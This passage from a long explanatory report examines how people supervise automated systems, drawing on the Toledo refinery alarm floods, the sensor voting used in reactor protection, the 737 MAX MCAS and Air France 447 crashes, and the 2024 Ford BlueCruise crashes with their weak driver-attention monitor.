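It would be wrong to conclude that the limits had achieved nothing. BP's figures for the console show a well-behaved alarm system on ordinary days:

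| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.9 | 0.2% |
| July (restart after a planned outage) | 31.2 | 13.1% |
| 19 September | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 20 September | 254.5 | 68.8% |

In January the refinery was well within the ISA limit of 1%, but a monthly average can hide a serious upset. One per cent of 30 days is 7.2 hours, and CSB points out that a seven-hour upset could overwhelm a single shift while the plant still met its target. The flood on 20 September was long enough to exceed the limit, since that day alone would have put the console in flood for 2.3% of a 30-day month, but a monthly figure comes too late to help the people on shift.

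The Toledo refinery shows that a plant can reduce its everyday alarms without making a major upset any more manageable. Removing a faulty sensor's constant false alarms is fairly easy, but reducing an alarm flood requires working out in advance which alarms a given upset will set off and suppressing those that give the operator no new information. One refinery can't show how the whole industry has changed, and upsets that operators handle well don't produce accident reports.

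CSB recommended that the refinery adopt EEMUA's alarm limits for upsets and analyse individual alarm floods. It also made a separate recommendation to ISA. CSB's *Status Change Summary* records that the refinery's new operator, the Ohio Refining Company, has put the EEMUA guidance into its alarm policy. The company now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and staff review each case where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. CSB has closed its recommendation to the refinery. It is not yet known whether the next major upset will produce fewer alarms.

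### When the automatic shutdown is the problem

CSB's first recommendation to the refinery was to prevent overfilling with engineered controls that do not rely solely on people. However, automatic protection may shut down a plant when nothing is wrong (a spurious trip), and it leaves operators with less practice.

Designers reduce spurious trips by making sensors vote. Suppose that, at any moment, each sensor has a 1% chance of wrongly calling for a shutdown and, in an accident, a 1% chance of failing to call for one. If the sensors fail independently, the chances are:

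| Arrangement | Wrongly calls for a shutdown | Misses a real accident |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either can trip the plant | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Designers with two sensors have to choose which kind of error to make rarer, but a third sensor lets them reduce both by a factor of more than 30. These reductions don't hold if one cause affects all the sensors, such as a manufacturing fault in the whole batch. Under KTA 3501, designers should therefore detect each accident, where they can, through two physically different measurements, such as neutron flux and pressure.

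Some spurious actions are also worse than others. KTA classes a reactor shutdown as clearly on the side of safety, because a false one cannot prevent any other protective action. Closing a valve, however, could block a pipe that the emergency cooling might need. Designers should avoid actions that could interfere with other protection in this way, and they have to justify any that remain. A single random fault in the protection system must not cause a damaging accident, even while part of the system is out of service for maintenance.

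The objection is stronger in a refinery, because the units feed one another. The trouble at Toledo began with the emergency shutdown of one unit. The shutdown procedure told operators to send the naphtha to storage, but nobody had planned for storage being unable to take it all. Restarting is risky as well, and every needless trip adds another restart. In July 2022, when the refinery was starting up after its outage, the console had about six times as many alarms per hour as in January.

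This is a reason to plan shutdowns so that the rest of the plant can cope with them, not to leave the decision to an overloaded operator. Operators at Toledo could also have put the crude oil unit on circulation, which keeps the oil moving inside the unit instead of sending it on to others. That would have been a little like the Mars rover stopping to wait for instructions. The unit had been unstable for hours, but the refinery had no guidance on which abnormal conditions should lead operators to do this. The conditions for stopping need to be written down beforehand, because the people who have to make the decision will be busy.

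Operators' lost practice is harder to restore. Western European regulators let a reactor rely on an operator within the first 30 minutes only if the plant can justify it, has clear written procedures, and regularly exercises them in a full-scope simulator. The Toledo refinery had a simulator for at least one other unit but none for the crude oil unit at the centre of the upset. The CSB found that operators often qualified to run that unit with little or no experience of managing an upset, and learned to do so on the job.

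## The Boeing 737 MAX and Air France 447: what was expected of pilots

Nuclear plant designers plan as if operators will do nothing useful for the first half-hour of an emergency, but Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would deal with one kind of failure within seconds. That failure occurred on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 had more than four minutes but never worked out that their aircraft had stalled.

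### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing countered this upward push with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

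MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. When that sensor's reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser. EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the Ethiopian report on flight 302, gives the rate as 0.27 degrees per second. A full activation lasted a little over nine seconds and moved the stabiliser about 2.5 degrees.

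Pilots could interrupt or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel, which they normally use to adjust the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. But MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches if the reading was still high. With a faulty sensor the reading stayed high, so each correction led to another activation. To end the cycle, the pilots had to flip two cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor.

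Before the first crash, most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators, who said the lack of guidance in manuals and training had made it harder for crews to respond. MCAS activated without the pilots' approval and without notifying them, which puts it near the top of the Sheridan and Verplank scale, although they could override it.

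### How many seconds?

Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It expected pilots to notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the column getting heavier, hold the nose up with the column, and then trim the force away. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure that includes using the cut-out switches.

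Official accounts differ on how quickly Boeing expected all this to happen:

| Source | Assumed response |
|---|---|
| NTSB | "Immediate", with no number of seconds |
| Indonesian investigators | 3 seconds |
| US House committee | 4 seconds |

The NTSB traces the word "immediate" to the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guide to flight testing, which tells manufacturers to assume that pilots will act at once to relieve a heavy control force. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the Indonesian investigators also linked the three seconds to FAA guidance. The figures of three and four seconds are probably compatible, because FAA guidance on testing autopilot failures in cruise adds a three-second delay after the pilot has recognised the fault, and recognising it might take another second. Either way, the number was a convention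 for test flights and was not based on timing ordinary airline crews in a cockpit full of alarms.

At 0.27 degrees per second, a few seconds make a large difference:

| Seconds before the pilot trims back | Stabiliser movement by then |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 degrees |
| 4 | 1.1 degrees |
| 10 | About 2.5 degrees, the full movement |

Boeing had some evidence that pilots might respond slowly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff published a report on the MAX in 2020, obtained the company's internal test data. According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee's view that Boeing had no duty to share this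 with the FAA or its customers, but that withholding it was inexcusable.

This one slow response shows that the "major" rating held only if pilots reacted quickly, though it can't show how often airline pilots would be that slow. Under the FAA's fail-safe principles, no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react therefore helped determine how many sensors the system used. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found that the lower rating also meant MCAS was not analyzed as rigorously, and that a more rigorous analysis could have revealed the problems with the design.

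Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing tested the failure. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots in its simulator had faced an unwanted activation up to the limit of what MCAS could do. But Indonesian investigators, in findings reproduced by AirInsight, said the simulator tests never considered the full stabiliser movement. The same investigators said Boeing did not test repeated activations. MCAS activated more than twenty times on the day of the first crash.

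### Lion Air 610

A mechanic had fitted a refurbished left angle-of-attack sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before, and it read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS had already activated on the aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew. The House committee reports that an off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat saw what was happening and told the others to use the cut-out switches. The NTSB's account of that flight doesn't mention him. The captain did not record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about the problem or the remedy.

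MCAS first activated on flight 610 when the crew retracted the flaps after take-off. It ran for 10 seconds, and the captain began to trim the nose back up about 11 seconds after it had started. The crew then extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS until they retracted them. MCAS then activated repeatedly, and the captain countered 21 of these activations in a little over five minutes, on average about four and a half seconds after each one started.

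That is close to the speed Boeing had assumed. The captain reacted quickly enough to keep the aircraft flying, but he never identified the cause or used the cut-out switches. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a runaway stabiliser by its continuous movement. This one stopped moving whenever the captain pressed the trim switch, so his own corrections probably made the problem harder to recognise.

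The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The cockpit recording contains no explanation of what he had been countering. In the next four activations, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for a total of 23 seconds, while the first officer trimmed nose-up for only about 10. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3 in less than a minute. A unit is about one degree, and zero is the nose-down end of the scale. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

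The Indonesian investigators thought the slow first response was understandable. The crew had reacted to the growing force on the column, not to MCAS itself, and pulling on the column is a natural first response to a dropping nose. Along with the design, the investigators listed the pilots' weaknesses in flying by hand, using checklists and communicating as contributing factors, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The pilots had already shown these weaknesses in training.

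### Ethiopian 302

The crew of flight 302 should have been better prepared than the Lion Air crew, because nine days after the Lion Air crash the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual. The change described the effects of a faulty sensor and added instructions to use the cut-out switches and leave them off.

| Time since MCAS first activated | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | MCAS begins a nine-second movement that takes the stabiliser to 2.1 units, from 4.6 |
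| 14 seconds | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds, reaching 2.3 units |
| 22 seconds | MCAS activates again |
| 28 seconds | The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds |
| 38 seconds | The crew uses the cut-out switches, with the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 1 minute 47 seconds | The first officer offers to trim by hand and soon reports that it isn't working |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | The cut-out switches are on again, and the crew trims nose-up twice, very briefly |
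| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS activates and moves the stabiliser to 1.0 unit |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | The recording ends |

The first officer, who had 361 hours of flying experience, suggested the switches. The crew took 38 seconds to identify the right remedy and apply it, which is quick compared with most diagnosis times in other industries but about ten times as long as Boeing had assumed.

By then the stabiliser was 2.3 units further nose-down than before MCAS first acted. The cut-out switches stopped MCAS from moving it again but disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to bring it back. They had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did.

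The crew could now only turn the stabiliser by hand, using a wheel beside the pilots' seats. But the engines had stayed close to take-off power, and the aircraft was now flying faster than its 340-knot limit. The faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air presses on the tail, and the more force it takes to turn the wheel. I in the time budget is usually a fixed number of seconds, but here it grew as the aircraft accelerated, until a correction that would have worked earlier was no longer physically possible. The crew restored the electric power, probably to trim, but used the switches only briefly before MCAS acted again.

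Investigators disagreed about how responsible the crew was for this. EAIB gave a single probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* reports that the NTSB wanted the crew's handling of the emergency listed as a cause too. The NTSB and France's investigation bureau, the BEA, said EAIB had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

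The objection has some merit, since reducing power would have slowed the aircraft and made the wheel easier to turn. But Boeing's assumption still fails, because the certification argument depended on ordinary crews responding correctly, and the crews on these three flights responded in three different ways, none of which Boeing had expected.

### One sensor, many alarms

A faulty angle-of-attack sensor affected much more than MCAS. The aircraft's computers also used its reading to correct the airspeed and altitude on the captain's side and to warn of a stall. From a single fault, the crews got:

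- a stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall and continued for most of each flight
- messages that the two airspeeds and the two altitudes disagreed
- other cautions, including one about the anti-ice system on the Ethiopian flight
- spoken warnings about losing height, and later an overspeed alarm.

Several of these alarms have their own checklists, but none of them indicated a problem with the stabiliser. The Lion Air captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, and the first officer took more than a minute to find it. Minutes later he was still working through it while answering air traffic control, which kept giving him new headings. The checklist was a reasonable choice for the alarms the crew could see, but it did not deal with the stabiliser movement that led to the crash.

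The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would and observed how the pilots responded, but without the stick shaker or the disagreement messages. The tests therefore measured U when pilots had only one thing to understand. In the cockpit, as in the refineries, multiple alarms slowed diagnosis, although there were far fewer of them.

A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing had intended every MAX to have this alert, but the software linked it to an optional display that only about a fifth of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and decided that it did not affect safety. Although the alert would not have prompted pilots to check the stabiliser, it could have shown the mechanics in Jakarta which part to examine the night before the Lion Air crash.

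The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert a failure might set off when they assume pilots will respond quickly. It also wanted cockpit systems that show crews which action is most urgent. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said there was a gap between the certification assumptions and the crews' real experience, though AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* notes that he cautioned that the NTSB had not analysed the pilots' actions.

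### What the redesign changed

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and its European counterpart, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), followed in January 2021. Boeing had changed MCAS in several ways:

- It compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The readings differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one.
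- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.
- It cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilots are unable to hold the nose up with the column.

Pilots now train for these failures in a simulator, and the sensor disagreement alert works on every aircraft.

The alert and the training should reduce U. The changes to MCAS itself matter more, because with them the aircraft's safety no longer depends on how quickly the pilots diagnose a bad sensor. The redesign did less about the other alarms. A failed sensor can still trigger the stick shaker, so EASA explicitly allowed crews to silence the shaker by cutting its power when the warning is false.

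### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The BEA reconstructed what followed in its 2012 final report.

Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that an aircraft uses to measure its airspeed. When the readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and one of the co-pilots took the controls. The loss of reliable airspeed readings also disabled the protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling an A330.

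The readings were wrong for about a minute at most. The aircraft was flying level, and the correct response was to keep its attitude and engine power about the same until the probes cleared. Instead, the co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. A stall warning sounded briefly at the start, then came on again about 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and continued for 54 seconds. The co-pilot kept the nose up, and the aircraft stalled at about 38,000 feet.

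The other co-pilot called the captain, who came back 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still raised. None of the three identified the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, killing everyone on board.

The crew could not have used all of that time for diagnosis, because recovering from a stall takes height, but they still had far longer than Boeing expected MAX pilots to need. The time budget failed because U never ended. S was practically zero, since two people were watching the instruments throughout, and the first steps of the correction, lowering the nose and keeping it down, would have taken only seconds.

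### A stall warning that stopped in the stall

The captain returned just as the stall warning stopped. The aircraft's computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, because the sensors are unreliable in very slow airflow. That rule is sensible for an aircraft on the ground, but in this stall the angle of attack was so extreme that the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst.

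When the co-pilot lowered the nose a little, the measured speed rose, the computers treated the readings as valid again, and the stall warning came back. It stopped when he raised the nose. A pilot judging his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was the mistake. Nobody can know how much this influenced the co-pilot, who had already held the nose up through 54 seconds of continuous warning. The captain had missed the beginning, so he lost one of the best clues to what was wrong when the warning was silent.

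Other indications were misleading too. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and returned several times, and sometimes indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The aircraft also shook as it stalled, which the BEA thought the crew might have taken for a sign of flying too fast.

### Training, displays or teamwork

Many explanations of the accident emphasise pilot training. The co-pilots had not practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude, and they had little experience of stalls. This is the loss of practice that Bainbridge warned about. Crews on other A330s and similar Airbuses had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and continued safely, so the situation was manageable. Their success helps to explain why few people saw the danger beforehand.

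Others put more weight on the displays. Flight 447's computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they did not display a message that made this plain. According to the NTSB, the BEA concluded that the series of failure messages did not help the crew quickly diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure. The BEA recommended that EASA study a dedicated warning for such cases, and rated the agency's response only "partially adequate". It also wanted regulators to consider giving pilots a direct display of the angle of attack, which would have been very useful on flight 447. On the MAX flights, the captain's display would have shown a false reading, so pilots would need to see readings from both sensors to know whether to trust either.

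Coordination in the cockpit also broke down. The captain had not said explicitly which co-pilot would be in charge while he was away. The A330's sidesticks are not linked, so the second co-pilot could not feel his colleague pulling back. The sticks are also small and easy to overlook. The second co-pilot noticed that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague to go down, but did not insist. Later, both moved their sticks at the same time.

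The BEA did not choose between these explanations, and its broader criticism also applies to the MAX. Designers and regulators had assumed that after a surprise, a crew would first keep the aircraft under control and then diagnose the problem well enough to find the right procedure. If the surprise is so great that the crew can do neither, all the safeguards that depend on them fail together. Training makes this less likely for foreseen failures. A clear display of the aircraft's actual state can help with unforeseen ones if the pilots are calm enough to read it.

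| | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the emergency | First MCAS activation | First MCAS activation | Autopilot disconnects |
| Time from then to the end of the flight | 9 minutes 21 seconds | 3 minutes 44 seconds | 4 minutes 23 seconds |
| Time to the first trim correction | 11 seconds | 14 seconds | Not applicable |
| Time to find the main remedy | Never | 38 seconds | Never |
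| Main obstacle | Repeated activations and the wrong checklist | Heavy forces at high speed | An unrecognised stall |

### One pilot in the cockpit

Regulators now have to decide whether a long flight needs two pilots at the controls all the time. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone, an arrangement EASA calls extended minimum-crew operations. It would let airlines make some long flights with two pilots instead of three or four.

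EASA commissioned a study of flying with one pilot in the cruise and published the findings in 2025. The researchers concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can adequately demonstrate that this is as safe as flying with two. A pilot alone may fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and has no colleague to catch mistakes. Toilet breaks are also a problem. The resting pilot can come back to help, but people who have just woken are often slow and confused for a while, an effect called sleep inertia.

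A sleeping pilot isn't checking the aircraft, so the time budget has no sampling interval, and the aircraft would need a reliable way to detect that the pilot is asleep and wake someone. The colleague would then have to walk to the cockpit, recover from sleep and catch up on events before correcting anything.

The accidents only partly support the case for a second pilot. The MAX flights got into trouble soon after take-off, when both pilots would be at the controls under this proposal too. Flight 447 was cruising with two pilots at the controls and still crashed. On the other hand, its captain took 97 seconds to return from a short break, and by then the aircraft was already falling. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, an extra pilot who had nothing else to do found the answer.

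EASA has not ruled out the idea permanently. It plans to look first at "smart cockpit" technology that could help two-pilot crews. That would let it test new aids while a second pilot is still there to notice when they fail.

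## Hands-free driving: the two Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024

Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself lack the simulator practice in handling failures that airline pilots get and the colleague pilots usually have beside them, and they often have only a few seconds to intervene. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E electric cars ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio, Texas, and the other in Philadelphia. Both Fords were using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free level 2 system. Three people died, none of them in the Fords. Investigators recovered data from both cars, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) gives an unusually precise account of where the drivers were looking.

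### What BlueCruise left to the driver

BlueCruise keeps the car in the middle of its lane, holds a speed the driver sets, and slows down behind slower traffic. On highways Ford has approved, drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. They must still watch the road and brake or steer when the system misses a hazard.

Ford designed the cruise control so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have only detected standing still. Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid false alarms. From far away, sensors can mistake a road sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped car, and sudden, needless braking endangers nearby traffic. Designers of reactor protection systems face the same trade-off between stopping unnecessarily and missing a real danger. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system,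 but it does not mention the 65 mph limit.

The separate automatic emergency braking system can respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but it brakes only when the camera and radar together detect a hazard with high confidence. Ford's representatives did not expect current sensors to do this for a stopped car at night and at highway speed. Rating organisations had tested emergency braking against a stopped vehicle only up to about 50 mph. On a dark highway, the driver was therefore the only reliable protection against hitting a stopped car.

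### Five seconds in San Antonio

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10. Investigators could not find out why, but its driver's blood alcohol level was nearly four times the legal limit. The road was straight and lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. Drivers approaching from behind had a clear view of it from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) away. One driver saw it late and changed lanes quickly to avoid it.

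The Ford followed some seconds later at 74.7 mph, at which speed 1,300 feet takes 12 seconds. Its driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car had already alerted him twice for looking away from the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. It gave no alert in the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Distance to the Honda (metres) |
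|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen | 167 to 120 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 120 to 107 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen | 107 to 53 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 53 to 40 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen | 40 to 7 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 7 to 0 |

Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." His three looks at the road add up to one second. (One passage of the NTSB report puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds, which is actually the length of the longest single look.)

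An attentive driver would have had enough time. With hard braking, the Ford needed about 64 metres to stop. At full speed it covered that distance in 1.9 seconds, so braking had to begin at least 1.9 seconds before the expected impact. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked up from a display inside the car took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. U + I is therefore about 4 seconds, which leaves 8 of the 12 seconds for S.

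The driver's looks at the road were too short for him to take anything in, although he looked up often enough by the standard of US guidelines for in-car screens. Those guidelines accept glances of up to 2 seconds, and he never looked away for more than 1.6 seconds at a time in the last five seconds before the crash.

On a quiet, lit road, the main clue that a car ahead has stopped is that it appears to grow. At a steady speed, its apparent size doubles whenever the time to impact halves, so the growth is slow at first. The Honda appeared to grow by only an eighth during the look that began 3.6 seconds before impact. It appeared to grow by a third during the next look, but by then the Ford could no longer stop in time.

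Drivers' expectations also matter. In laboratory tests, people could detect hazards from less than half a second of driving video when half of the clips contained one. When only 1% of clips did, people shown the clips briefly missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A stopped car in the centre lane of a nearly empty highway is probably even rarer.

The look at 3.6 seconds was the last that could have made much difference. If the driver had recognised the Honda then and braked hard 1.5 seconds later, the Ford would have stopped just short of it. If he had taken 2 seconds to brake, the Ford would have hit the Honda at about 30 mph. The NTSB cites crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph, so even late braking might well have saved the Honda's driver.

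### A timer that a glance could reset

A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel, with a chime unless the driver is already looking at the panel. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.

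Five seconds is a long time at highway speed. At 74.7 mph, a car travels 167 metres in that time. The timer also went back to zero as soon as the camera detected a forward look of just 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 5 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and continue like this indefinitely without an alert, which gives

share of time looking away = 5 ÷ (5 + 0.2) = 96%

or almost 58 seconds of every minute. The San Antonio driver looked away for 80% of the last five seconds, and the monitor classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Over the last 30 seconds, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for between 14 and 20.

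Ford's timer limited the time between a driver's looks at the road but did little to ensure that those looks were useful. The monitor accepted looks at the highway that lasted half as long as a glance at one of Senders's dials.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has stricter criteria for the monitors in cars with its top ratings. This comparison uses the NTSB's summary of them:

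| | Ford's monitor in 2024 | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected when they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

A monitor that met these criteria would have given the San Antonio driver his last alert at least two seconds earlier. He also looked away from the road for a total of 14 to 20 seconds, which is over the 10-second limit. But a 2-second look at the road resets that total, and the data don't show whether he took one between the two alerts, so it is uncertain whether a further warning would have come in time.

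Under the Euro NCAP rule, a driver could also spend almost 80% of the time looking away. The driver could look away four times for 2.4 seconds each, glimpsing the road in between, and then watch the road for 2 seconds. The looks away total 9.6 seconds, just under the limit, and the 2 seconds of watching restart the count. The rule is still a considerable improvement, because it requires a proper look at the road about every ten seconds, which Ford's timer never did.

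The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published tests for these monitors in March 2024. The tests check how accurately the monitors track the eyes and head, whether they detect a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether the car registers a weight on the steering wheel as a hand. Both IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* have rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other manufacturers' systems, so the crashes can't be blamed on an unusually poor product.

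### Philadelphia

The crash in Philadelphia eight days later is harder to interpret, because alcohol, speed and probably a phone contributed. At 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed both men. One was standing on the road and the other was getting out of his car.

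The NTSB estimates that the woman's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. She also tested positive for the active chemical in cannabis.

Her speed left little time. The road curved over a slight crest, so the Elantra came into view only about 524 feet ahead. The table repeats the calculation for San Antonio with the figures for this road, again allowing 2 seconds to respond:

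| Seconds | San Antonio, 75 mph | Philadelphia, 71 mph | Philadelphia, 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car in view (H) | 12 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Driver responds (U) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latest start of braking before impact (I) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Left for looking away (S) | 8 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the driver recognising a stopped car as soon as it is in view. In Philadelphia, another car swerved around the Elantra just ahead of the Ford and may have hidden it at first. Even so, a fixed alert timer can be badly suited to the road. An alert after 5 seconds would have left a few seconds to spare in San Antonio, but at 71 mph in Philadelphia, the Ford would already have hit the Elantra. BlueCruise did not make its alerts stricter in the work zone.

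The monitor recorded the woman looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds and classed her as attentive with high confidence. A picture the camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators recreated her position in a parked Mach-E. A volunteer looked straight at a phone in the same place, first with the phone sideways and then upright, and both times the monitor classified him as looking at the road. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly classified him as looking away. The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object above the wheel that blocks the view ahead.

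This test had only one volunteer, in a stationary car. That is enough to show the flaw exists, but not what the woman was doing when she crashed. Phone records show no call or text at the time, but investigators never obtained the phone. Alcohol alone might explain why she did not react, so we can learn little from the crash about how well a sober driver would have supervised the car.

The car's sensors did no better, registering the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact with a confidence of zero out of five. The system called for a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

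### Causes, recommendations and Ford's position

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. It attributed this in San Antonio to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and overreliance on the automation. In Philadelphia it attributed the failure to alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, as well as distraction, probably by a phone, and overreliance. The contributing factors were the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda in San Antonio, and the driver's speed and Ford's failure to limit it in Philadelphia. Ford offered a speed assistant that follows the posted limit, but drivers could leave it off or set it to allow 20 mph above the limit.

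The NTSB recommended that:

- Ford's monitors in new cars should warn drivers about short looks away that add up, and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it.
- New Fords should keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and should limit speeding.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, should require better monitoring and data recording in all new level 2 cars.
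- The Department of Transportation should issue guidelines for level 2 systems, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can handle.

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and those to Ford cover only new vehicles. It did not recommend that Ford make its cruise control respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph, although a lower maximum speed would have much the same effect.

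A separate US rule may do more to prevent crashes into stopped cars. From September 2029, emergency braking in most new cars must prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, even at night. At up to 90 mph it must at least brake, but the rule sets no minimum amount. The NTSB estimates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it braked at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. With automatic braking, as with the automatic shut-off on the tank, the driver's response time would matter much less.

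Ford defended its design to investigators, saying its approach to false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry. In a letter dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford's chief executive to respond to the recommendations within 90 days. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next generation of BlueCruise will do more by itself, handling merges and interchanges from on-ramp to off-ramp, still under the driver's supervision.

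### Tesla's approval in Europe

European law goes further than American law on monitoring. The EU has required distraction-warning systems in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The current dispute there is about Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more ambitious level 2 system. The Netherlands approved it in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems of this kind.

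Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request. In early September, Popa expected an EU-wide vote in October. Without the review, outsiders cannot judge how much the approval depended on drivers staying attentive, though a regulator may have good reason to protect commercial secrets.

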